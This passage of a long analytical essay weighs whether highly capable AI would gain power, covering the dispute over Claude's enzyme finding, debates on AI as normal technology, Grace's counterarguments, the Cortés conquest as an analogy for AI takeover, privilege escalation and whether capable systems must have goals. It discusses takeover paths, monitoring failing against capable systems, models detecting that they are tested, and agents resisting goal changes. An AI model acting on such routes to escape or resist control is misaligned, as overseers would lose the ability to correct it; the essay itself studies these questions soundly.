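$$d = n^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = n^2 + n(n-1)(n-2)$$

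The extra term is zero in the first three frames. In the fourth, where $n = 3$, the first law predicts a distance of 9 and the second predicts 15. Seeing that frame would rule out at least one of them, but one can always write another law that fits every frame seen so far.

A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that a good reasoner prefers simple laws, which favours $n^2$ over its artificial rival but doesn't help much with gravity. The simplest law for the apple is constant acceleration, which is wrong for the Moon. Under Newton's law, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth, but this changes the apple's position by only about two nanometres over the first 20 centimetres of the fall. If each pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre, the difference is 500,000 times too small to see. Filming the same apple for longer would hardly help. Newton had the orbits of the Moon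 and planets to work with, and the early evidence for general relativity came from Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending near the Sun.

On the apple, titotal has the stronger argument. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses, but a list that includes the right theory and a great many wrong ones is of limited use when the best action depends on which theory is right. Often it doesn't. An agent that only wants to catch the apple can use any law that predicts where it will land. Missing knowledge matters when the remaining explanations would require different actions, and a more capable agent will usually have fewer explanations left.

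### What an agent can infer, look up or test

An agent can infer some of its context from evidence it already has. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes a test in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, received a short prompt and a contract laboratory's unformatted instrument files. Claude worked out an undocumented file format and put a compound's purity at 96.4%, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. A weaker model might have needed the manual. Some models also infer from clues in a task that they are being tested.

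Other facts are impossible to infer but easy to find or ask for. An agent can't deduce a company's holiday policy, but can look it up in the staff handbook. A model can read a handbook in seconds, so for written information the main obstacles are permission and format. An Anthropic article about agents in biology retells a story from the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who built a small web app with AI help and then lost a week setting up logins, payments and deployment. Instructions existed, but following them meant visiting web pages and clicking through menus. Asking also requires somebody willing to answer, as Burke found out.

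People can write down more of their working knowledge than a strict reading of Polanyi suggests. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an attempt to have Claude design proteins that attach to chosen targets. This normally takes expertise in biology, molecular modelling and fast-changing software tools. People wrote the working knowledge for such a project into a single prompt of roughly 16,000 words, according to eWeek, and left Claude to choose where on each target the protein should attach. Claude also had up to 12,500 hours on specialised chips. Much of the context came from people, but once it was in a prompt, any number of copies of the model could use it.

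Some facts can be learned only by experiment or by waiting, such as whether a new drug works or what a customer will decide next week. Better reasoning reduces the number of experiments without removing the need for them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations, and each test takes a week and gives a yes or no. Checking the explanations one at a time could take 999 weeks, or about 19 years. An agent that designs every test to eliminate half of the remaining explanations needs ten weeks. No agent can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten such tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 possibilities. An agent with enough laboratories might run several tests at once.

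An agent's lack of context is a weak safeguard when the agent could infer the missing facts or look them up. It is a stronger safeguard when people control access to those facts, or when the agent could learn them only through slow experiments that others can see.

### Who found the enzyme?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding that the company's scientists had supported with "only high-level direction". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They picked 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of these, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines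 a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

People clearly supplied the goal. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say they chose reverse transcriptases as the test case. Conventional software for such searches finds only features that somebody has specified in advance, but according to Yoon and colleagues, the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual.

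The dispute is about how much that moment depended on human knowledge. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying the same enzymes with colleagues for four years and had kept unpublished drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", Recul reports. Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin made a similar point. He noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that such systems do grunt work well "when orchestrated by experts".

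Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares the announcement with the technical report and finds that the search ran without human intervention, but that the authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, whom Recul also quotes, considers the change real because an agent followed a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

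Both sides could be partly right. Claude may have spotted the repeats unaided after experts had pointed it to a promising family of enzymes and told it what an interesting candidate looks like. How much expertise the initial prompt contained therefore matters more than whether anyone intervened during the 21 hours. Even if Mestre's team saw the pattern first, Claude could have found it independently.

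Some biologists object to the word "discovery" for another reason. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) cites a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. Anthropic's human scientists have begun that work in the laboratory. They found that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules when the virus infects a bacterium, which suggests that the repeats have a function, but as of October 2026 nobody knew what it was.

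## How much power intelligence gives without resources or cooperation

An agent can know everything about its situation and still lack the means to act in it. A burglar who learns the code to a vault while in prison can't open it. Several critics of the idea that AI could take over start from this point, arguing that power comes mainly from resources and other people's cooperation, and that intelligence does not automatically bring either.

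### From capability to power to loss of control

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI's impact depends on power rather than intelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect it to transform the economy over decades, and see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

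In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people can prevent highly capable AI systems from becoming powerful. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive work.) They expect capability to keep rising, but they see it as a property of the system, whereas power depends on how people design the environment in which the system operates. They therefore reject the view that a highly capable system will gain power from its capability until people can no longer control it.

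Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, begins his description of "powerful AI" with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels. He then lists taking actions on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. This second list describes what people have allowed the system to do. A model that can prove theorems can't order materials until somebody connects it to a supplier and a source of money.

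The last link also needs its own evidence, because AI systems could gain power without people losing control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor propose preventing such a loss of control with audits, continuous monitoring and the security principle of least privilege, which gives each system only the access its task requires. A guide in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, adds that many limits on an AI system's power are external, so the system can't overcome them by improving its own technical design.

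Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to keep limits on AI because businesses will have strong incentives not to deploy it without adequate oversight, with regulation reinforcing those incentives where necessary. They cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand each round of testing.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he and his colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, while the most aggressive users will set the pace. They cite one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose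 from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use began without a decision by the institutions involved. In their scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI developers, governments and armed forces, and developers already use their own latest models.

The figures show that people readily consult AI, but not that they give it power. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still signs the prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. But AI agents are of little use without permission to run commands and change files, so people who switch from chatbots to agents also give AI some power to act. Alexander and his colleagues are probably right that convenience will outweigh caution where mistakes do little harm, but the history of self-driving cars favours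 Narayanan and Kapoor where a mistake can kill someone.

The two sides disagree more sharply about whether external controls would work. The AI Futures Project team agree that audits and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, but they expect these measures to fail against a far more capable adversary, just as a good password does not stop a national intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies secure their computers but also try to make sure their employees are not spies. The team similarly want AI itself to be trustworthy, so that controls are not the only thing preventing a takeover.

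### How much can bottlenecks slow AI down?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of its effects more than capability does.

They illustrate this with medicine. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. If work that AI can accelerate takes up a share $s$ of a project's time, and AI does that work $N$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

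$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/N}$$

If discovering a drug takes four years and trials take eight, making discovery 100 times faster would cut the total from 12 years to just over eight. Making discovery instantaneous would save only another two weeks, whereas halving the length of the trials would save four years. Kapoor and colleagues therefore start their analysis with bottlenecks, and ask how institutions could test drugs faster without giving up safety.

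However, the bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits do not necessarily delay its harms. A drug company has to wait for regulators, but a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails needs nobody's approval. The criminal may face other bottlenecks, such as spam filters and suspicious recipients. Kapoor and colleagues want to strengthen such defences, and argue that resilience is the most neglected way to manage AI risks.

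*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the inference that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. The effects may be gradual only at first. If AI makes one in a thousand of an industry's decisions and its share doubles every year, it will make about 3% of them after five years, which would look like slow adoption, and practically all of them after ten.

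The objection is right that slow early growth fits both views, but Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that laws, habits and organisations change slowly for reasons that better AI does not remove. Alexander and his colleagues reply that AI developers face few such obstacles, and that a superintelligent system could help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. Whether AI can do much of its own research therefore matters a great deal to Alexander. The 2025 newsletter guide argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because the bottlenecks are external. By November 2026, however, Kapoor and colleagues had made measuring recursive self-improvement one of their four research directions.

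### AI as a way of organising people

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi put even less weight on the intelligence of individual systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that it is a mistake to regard large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". They compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relationships among people. A language model connects its users with the many people who wrote the text it learned from, even though users feel they are dealing only with a machine.

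If Farrell and Shalizi are right, anyone studying a model's effects should ask who uses it, whose work it draws on and which institutions it alters. This is useful advice, but it does not support the inference that a model is safe because it has no motives of its own. Bureaucracies have organised wars and markets have caused depressions, though neither has motives apart from those of the people in it. A model that did not start as a self-motivated agent can also act as one after somebody gives it tools and a goal.

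### A genius in the Stone Age

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), who researches the future of AI, responds to the common argument that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent would dominate humans. She considers what intelligence has done for people on their own by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of a great many other people, who shared and accumulated their discoveries. He also benefits from better coordination, through banks and instant messaging.

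David Chapman argues in *Better without AI* that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Their power began to grow rapidly only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture accumulated and not because people were born cleverer. Like Henrich's account of the explorers at Cooper's Creek, this supports the view that an isolated intelligence achieves little.

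Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI as clever as one person to achieve what a society can. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, worked on it. People who imagine a slightly superhuman AI inventing better weapons by itself are expecting one mind to do the work of a project that size.

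But a single AI system can become many. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that developers can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, and can run it faster by giving it more computing power. *The Problem* adds that giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. A thousand copies of a model that matches one engineer, each thinking 100 times as fast, would do as much thinking as a hundred thousand engineers. A developer with spare chips can start another copy almost at once, whereas it takes more than twenty years to raise and train a new engineer.

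This answers much of Grace's objection about numbers, but most Manhattan Project workers built and ran enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking could not have replaced that physical work. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may contribute less to a project than a thousand researchers with different ideas. The advantage is greatest in software and mathematics, where an agent can do most of the work on a computer.

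Copies of an AI can also share new knowledge. One training update reaches every copy, whereas each human student has to learn a skill separately. In 2025, AI Snake Oil described models that could not acquire new skills from experience without such an update, but copies can exchange written notes without waiting for one. Grace guesses that AI systems will easily beat people at extracting information from human knowledge and at coordinating. Her objection is therefore strongest against a single AI only a little above human level.

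### Why the cleverest people don't run the world

Grace also objects that intelligence is only one source of power, along with money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy. She knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh the rest, and copying answers this objection less directly. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. Among humans, she reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are somewhat smarter than their voters, but not radically so.

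One reply is that people differ too little in ability for these comparisons to show what intelligence can do. Grace doubts it. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale. For a gap of $d$ points, that scale gives the weaker player an expected score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

A chess player rated 2,000 Elo points below an opponent should score about one point in 100,000 games. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach world champion level until 1997, so AI took about four decades to cross the range of human ability at chess.

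The gap between strong and weak chess players shows that people can differ enormously in a skill. But much of that gap comes from practice, so it is weak evidence of how widely general intelligence varies. Chess also gives both players the same pieces, whereas in politics one side may start with an army and the other without one. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, similarly thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning.

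Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and history, once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas. Someone objected that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts that his definition in effect equated intelligence with power, and adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person in history. He now argues that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but he and the many other inventors like him together helped Britain build an empire.

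Patel's example is also a reason to take groups of AI systems seriously. A commenter on his essay replies that thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable AI could cooperate as clever societies do, and might combine a physicist's grasp of technology with a politician's understanding of people. Patel expects fully automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary business methods. He does not deny that AI could seek power, but claims that current training, which rewards skills such as coding, is not strongly linked to gaining power.

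Earning money is the easiest way to turn skill into resources. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a model that sells software, and each copy brings in 20% more every month than it costs to run. If the owner keeps the surplus, there will still be 100 copies after two years, but if the owner spends it on more copies, there will be nearly 900 after one year and nearly 8,000 after two, as long as customers and chips don't run out.

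Grace expects people to own AI systems and receive what the systems earn, since a system does not need wages to do the work it was trained for. The owner would then gain power, while the AI would gain it only if it controlled the bank account or could influence the person who did. That is an obstacle for an AI with aims of its own, but not for an owner with harmful aims, whose resources grow with every copy of the system.

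Persuasion is the other main way an agent could turn intelligence into power. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander and his colleagues see no reason why AI's persuasive ability should stop at the human level. They suggest that someone who had only seen one village could not have predicted the charisma of Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

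Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, AI systems may still be able to gain access. Trained human fraudsters already persuade people to hand over passwords, and software can hold thousands of conversations at once. In most cases, an AI agent would not need to persuade people to act against their interests, because giving it access saves them time or money. In one of Grace's own scenarios, AI systems have no property or votes but speak so persuasively that people are at constant risk of willingly handing them power.

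### Mines, factories and power stations

An essay in the magazine Noema argues that any way AI could drive humanity extinct would face physical constraints. AI systems run on chips, which need factories, electricity and refined materials. If every person died tomorrow, data centres would soon lose power, and software could not repair the power lines. An AI that wanted to outlast humanity would first need machines able to maintain that whole supply chain and build more machines.

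The checkpoints would probably give people time to notice and respond, because building mines and factories takes years and is hard to hide. The checkpoints are less reassuring in the case of an AI that does not care about its own survival, or a person who uses AI to help make a weapon, since neither needs an industry that can run without people. People can also remove checkpoints for ordinary reasons. A company that automates a factory to cut its wage bill removes a stage at which an AI would have needed human workers. If many companies do this, an AI could use an automated supply chain that it did not have to build in secret.

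### Cortés and Pizarro

The arguments so far rest largely on comparisons with individuals. The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a better test of what a small group can do, because the conquerors arrived with few people and ended up ruling millions.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru, although Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby.

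In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, treated these conquests as precedents for a takeover by AI. He noted that the Spaniards had a tiny share of the region's resources, knew little about the places they were invading, and quarrelled among themselves. Their weapons, experience and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not by an enormous margin. He argued that if this was enough to conquer an empire, it is less implausible that an AI with few resources could take over in mildly favourable conditions.

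Critics of this reading point to disease, local allies and existing rivalries. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed many of its defenders, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. The Inca Empire had just fought a civil war over the succession after its emperor died, probably in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. Tens of thousands of people from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented Aztec power fought alongside Cortés at the siege. The Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of them, and the expedition would probably have ended there if Tlaxcala had not taken in the survivors.

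Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in November 1519, almost a year before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, so disease can't explain his early success, though it probably helps explain his final victory. Kokotajlo also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 for Portugal, among people who had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. Albuquerque won these important ports with a small force, but he did not bring down an inland empire.

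Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition to Florida shows that Spanish equipment was far from sufficient for conquest. In 1520, the governor of Cuba had sent Narváez to arrest Cortés with a larger force than Cortés had, but Cortés defeated him and recruited most of his men. Eight years later, Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 soldiers and the same kinds of weapons and horses that had helped to conquer Mexico. He found no empire with discontented subjects and won no lasting allies. Only four members of the expedition ever reached Mexico. Narváez was evidently a worse commander than Cortés, so the lack of allies may not fully explain why he failed where Cortés succeeded.

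Kokotajlo's reading supports the premise that an agent can start with few resources and acquire the rest. Cortés gained his allies after he arrived. The Tlaxcalans fought him at first, and he won them over with a mixture of force and negotiation, helped by Malintzin, an enslaved woman who interpreted for him. The critics' reading supports Grace's premise that power depends on cooperation and on circumstances that nobody's intelligence created. Both premises can be true, because Cortés exploited a rivalry that he could not have created.

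The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are weak evidence about the power of intelligence itself. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, argues that a significantly smarter and better organised newcomer typically rebuilds its environment to suit its own ends. But there is no good reason to think the Spaniards were smarter than the people they conquered. They had steel, horses, ships and experience of earlier conquests, so the case shows what those advantages can achieve. Applying it to AI requires the further assumption that a highly capable system would gain comparable advantages by thinking. People today also have an important advantage, because developers can inspect and test an AI system before they release it, whereas Moctezuma could only send envoys to find out who had landed on his coast.

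The critics' reading is also less reassuring than it may seem. The Tlaxcalans joined the alliance because it offered them a way to defeat an enemy, not because they were fooled into serving an obviously hostile power. A company that gives an AI agent access because its competitors have done so makes a similar calculation, and each company's decision can be reasonable even if the combined result is not.

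### Does access stay where people put it?

One kind of power in this dispute is keyholder power, which belongs to whoever has the key, as when a billionaire logs in to a bank account and moves money. It needs no cleverness, and it often depends on facts that nobody can work out, such as a random password. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* describes the other kind. In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining more permissions than one was granted, and the essay describes intelligence as the ability to do this in the world at large.

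Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people set how much access AI has and can keep it fixed. In the model where opportunity grows as capability raised to the power $k$, their view implies that people can hold $k$ near zero however capable AI becomes. Alexander and his colleagues expect $k$ to be well above zero, because people will give more access to systems that do more useful work and because a sufficiently capable system could obtain access that people withhold. Grace's objections suggest that $k$ is small for an AI that people distrust and do not pay, but larger for one that can coordinate many copies and persuade people.

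An agent can take access or be given it, and each calls for different safeguards. Passwords, monitoring and least privilege can stop an agent from taking permissions, but they don't prevent an authorised person from granting them. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* quotes an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that people could eventually lose power through incremental improvements in AI, even if AI systems make no coordinated attempt to seize it. If so, people could follow every rule about permissions and still give away more power than they intended.

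An agent's power also depends on whether people can take back the access they gave it. A manager can easily close an AI agent's account in its first week. After five years, that could be harder if the staff who used to do the work have left and other systems depend on the agent's output. Tlaxcala could have turned the Spaniards away in the summer of 1520, when a few hundred exhausted men arrived at its border. A generation later, Spain governed the country around it, and Tlaxcala was petitioning the Spanish king to protect the privileges it had earned as an ally.

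## Whether a highly capable system must have goals

An agent with no goals has no use for knowledge or access. If a system could become extremely capable without acquiring any goals, it would have no motivation, and the safety inference would hold for it until somebody gave it a task. Whether this is possible depends partly on what "intelligence" means and partly on what training does to a system.

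### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In principle, then, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a system far cleverer than any human could devote itself to counting grains of sand on a beach.

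Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which does not require caring about the right things. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all of his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. That preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

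The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom notes that even people who knew how to build a superintelligent system might find it hard to give it the goal they wanted. The thesis applies to agents that already have final goals, so it leaves open whether every intelligent system has them. Zador and LeCun can use it to support their argument that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, but it also implies that intelligence doesn't bring kindness.

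Planning requires a goal, just as choosing a route requires a destination, but the goal can be temporary and can come from another person. A well-known mathematical definition of intelligence treats goals in much this way.

### A definition with goals built in

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed many psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed it as a formula:

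$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the intelligence of an agent $\pi$, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ is anything the agent can interact with, such as a game or a maze. After each action, it returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and in which no agent's expected total reward exceeds 1.

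The remaining term, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, is the weight given to each environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts eight times as much as one that takes 13. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue collects nearly all the available reward in chess but very little elsewhere, so its total is low. The formula is a definition rather than a practical test, because no program can calculate $K$ exactly.

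The formula represents goals as rewards, which come from the environment. One environment may reward an agent for turning left and another for turning right, and an agent must succeed in both to score well. Its goals are therefore more like instructions it is given than ambitions of its own. Legg and Hutter add that in a narrow sense the agent does have a fixed goal, which is to collect reward, whatever produces it. They compare it to an animal that wants treats and will perform whatever trick earns them.

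Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having any objective, but they say nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would be "of no practical consequence". This 2007 argument is the motivational half of the necessity claim. It also shows a limitation of the measure, which cannot distinguish an agent that is unable to earn a reward from one that, like the expert burglar, isn't interested in it.

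### Intelligence as a resource

Eric Drexler thinks people misunderstand AI because they picture intelligence as a being with a will. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he describes it as a capacity for solving problems, and hence as a resource that people can organise in many ways. One model may solve geometry problems while another designs proteins. Developers can copy each model, combine it with others and run it millions of times without creating a single entity called "the AI".

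Drexler also separates learning from doing. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and adults because of what they can do. In people the two abilities go together, but developers typically train a model and test it before deploying it, so they can control what it learns. Drexler also finds self-improvement less exotic when it is treated as a collection of research tasks that different systems carry out. He concludes that people should ask what to do with AI rather than what "it" will do with them.

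The search that found the ART enzyme system fits this description quite well, since one model supplied the skill and Anthropic's scientists supplied the goal. But the example also shows how little separates a resource from an agent, because running the model in a loop with a goal and some tools produces an agent for as long as the loop lasts. Drexler grants in a footnote that powerful agents are possible and would pose security challenges, but he expects them to add surprisingly little value because other arrangements would be equally capable and easier to manage. Developers have built many agents since then, so they evidently see more value in them than he did. His argument shows that intelligence can exist without lasting goals of its own, but it doesn't show that people will keep it that way.

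### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the usual case for existential risk from AI relies on two premises that use different ideas of intelligence. The first premise, that high intelligence is compatible with any goal, holds only if intelligence means skill at choosing means. The second is that a machine could escape human control, but this would take general intelligence, which includes the ability to consider whether a goal is worth pursuing. They concluded that the two premises cannot be combined.

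Archer and Suhendra (2026) make a similar objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They point out that a chess engine operates in a closed world and cannot recognise that a game is pointless. A system that can handle the real world has to cope with situations nobody foresaw, which includes recognising when events have made an instruction absurd. They consider it a contradiction to imagine a machine general enough to overpower humanity that still carries out a silly command to the letter. In their view, current language models only continue "plots" that people have begun and cannot question the plot itself. They argue that when such a model appears to go rogue, it has reached the limits of its generality.

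The reply is that an agent can question a goal without rejecting it. A burglar who asks whether burglary is worth the trouble may decide that it is. She has to judge it by some standard, such as money or excitement, which comes from what she already wants. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He lists some exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the goal of keeping its word so that others will trust it, or one that already has the goal of becoming more compassionate. In both cases, though, the agent's reason to change is something it already wants.

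Critics can answer that reflection uncovers reasons that do not depend on what an agent already wants, such as moral facts. Bostrom responds that an agent might lack the ability to grasp such facts and still plan very well. Refusing to call that agent generally intelligent would not reduce the damage it could do.

Archer and Suhendra are more persuasive about competence. An assistant that never noticed when an instruction had stopped making sense would be a poor one, and developers have good reason to correct that. But an agent can understand what somebody meant by an instruction without wanting the same thing. If current systems really cannot question their instructions, that is hardly reassuring either, because a system can cause a lot of harm by following a bad instruction exactly. Archer and Suhendra accept that AI poses other risks.

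### Why success at long tasks might require wanting

Even if a system could be highly capable without goals, the methods that make AI capable might produce goals anyway. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a version of this argument in 2023. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. AI at the time was poor at long projects and seemed to want very little, and Soares suggested that these were more or less the same fact.

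Soares uses "want" to describe only how an AI behaves, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A car's navigation system wants to reach its destination in roughly this sense, because it finds a new route after every wrong turn or closed road. Soares argues that long tasks require a lot of this behaviour, because plans keep going wrong and an agent that drifted towards a new target after each setback would rarely finish anything.

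Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, and that any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It will complete a task of 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and a task of 10,000 steps almost never. If it notices and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, it will complete the longer task about 90% of the time. To recognise a mistake, however, it must compare the result with a target.

MIRI takes a similar position in *The Problem*, which argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Soares supports the second point by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting good food, warmth and admiration, and later invented contraception. Similarly, he argues, a system that has to pursue some target to do well in training need not end up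 pursuing the one its developers intended.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected that this sense of "want" is too weak to support a warning about takeover. A model that is good at answering "which action would get the most of X?" can answer the same question about Y, so its user can change what it pursues by changing the question. Such a warning depends on the system having goals that people cannot change or test so easily. Christiano did expect more capable systems to want things in the behavioural sense, but he thought they would most likely want reward, or something that reliably goes with it, because training selects for high reward in many different settings.

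Soares has argued elsewhere that the world is too unpredictable for a system to hand over a complete plan and stop. A research programme of 20 experiments with three possible outcomes each has about 3.5 billion possible courses, so something has to keep reasoning as the results come in. One of his critics answered that people can ask a model for the next step after each result. In that case the model only answers questions, but the person and the model, through repeated questioning, together keep steering towards the outcome.

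Soares seems right that at least the system as a whole must want something, in his behavioural sense, to complete a long task. But the goal need not belong to the model or outlast the task. How long a goal lasts and who can change it matter a great deal for the inference about safety, because most final goals would give an agent some reason to resist being changed.

Some indirect evidence links success at long tasks to persistence. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of qualities that might underlie such success, including persistence and adaptability. Agents' scores on one adaptability test correlated at .95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and three other tests had correlations above .8. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because strong models tend to beat weak ones on nearly every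 test. They also do not show whether an agent persists because it is able to or because it is inclined to.

### Measuring effort separately from skill

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

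$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]$ is the model's average result, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the average result of acting at random, and $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]$ is the best average result that something with the model's capabilities could get. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's skills would give 17 cm and the model actually reaches 16 cm, then its goal-directedness is 0.5. A clumsy model can still score 1 by doing the best it can.

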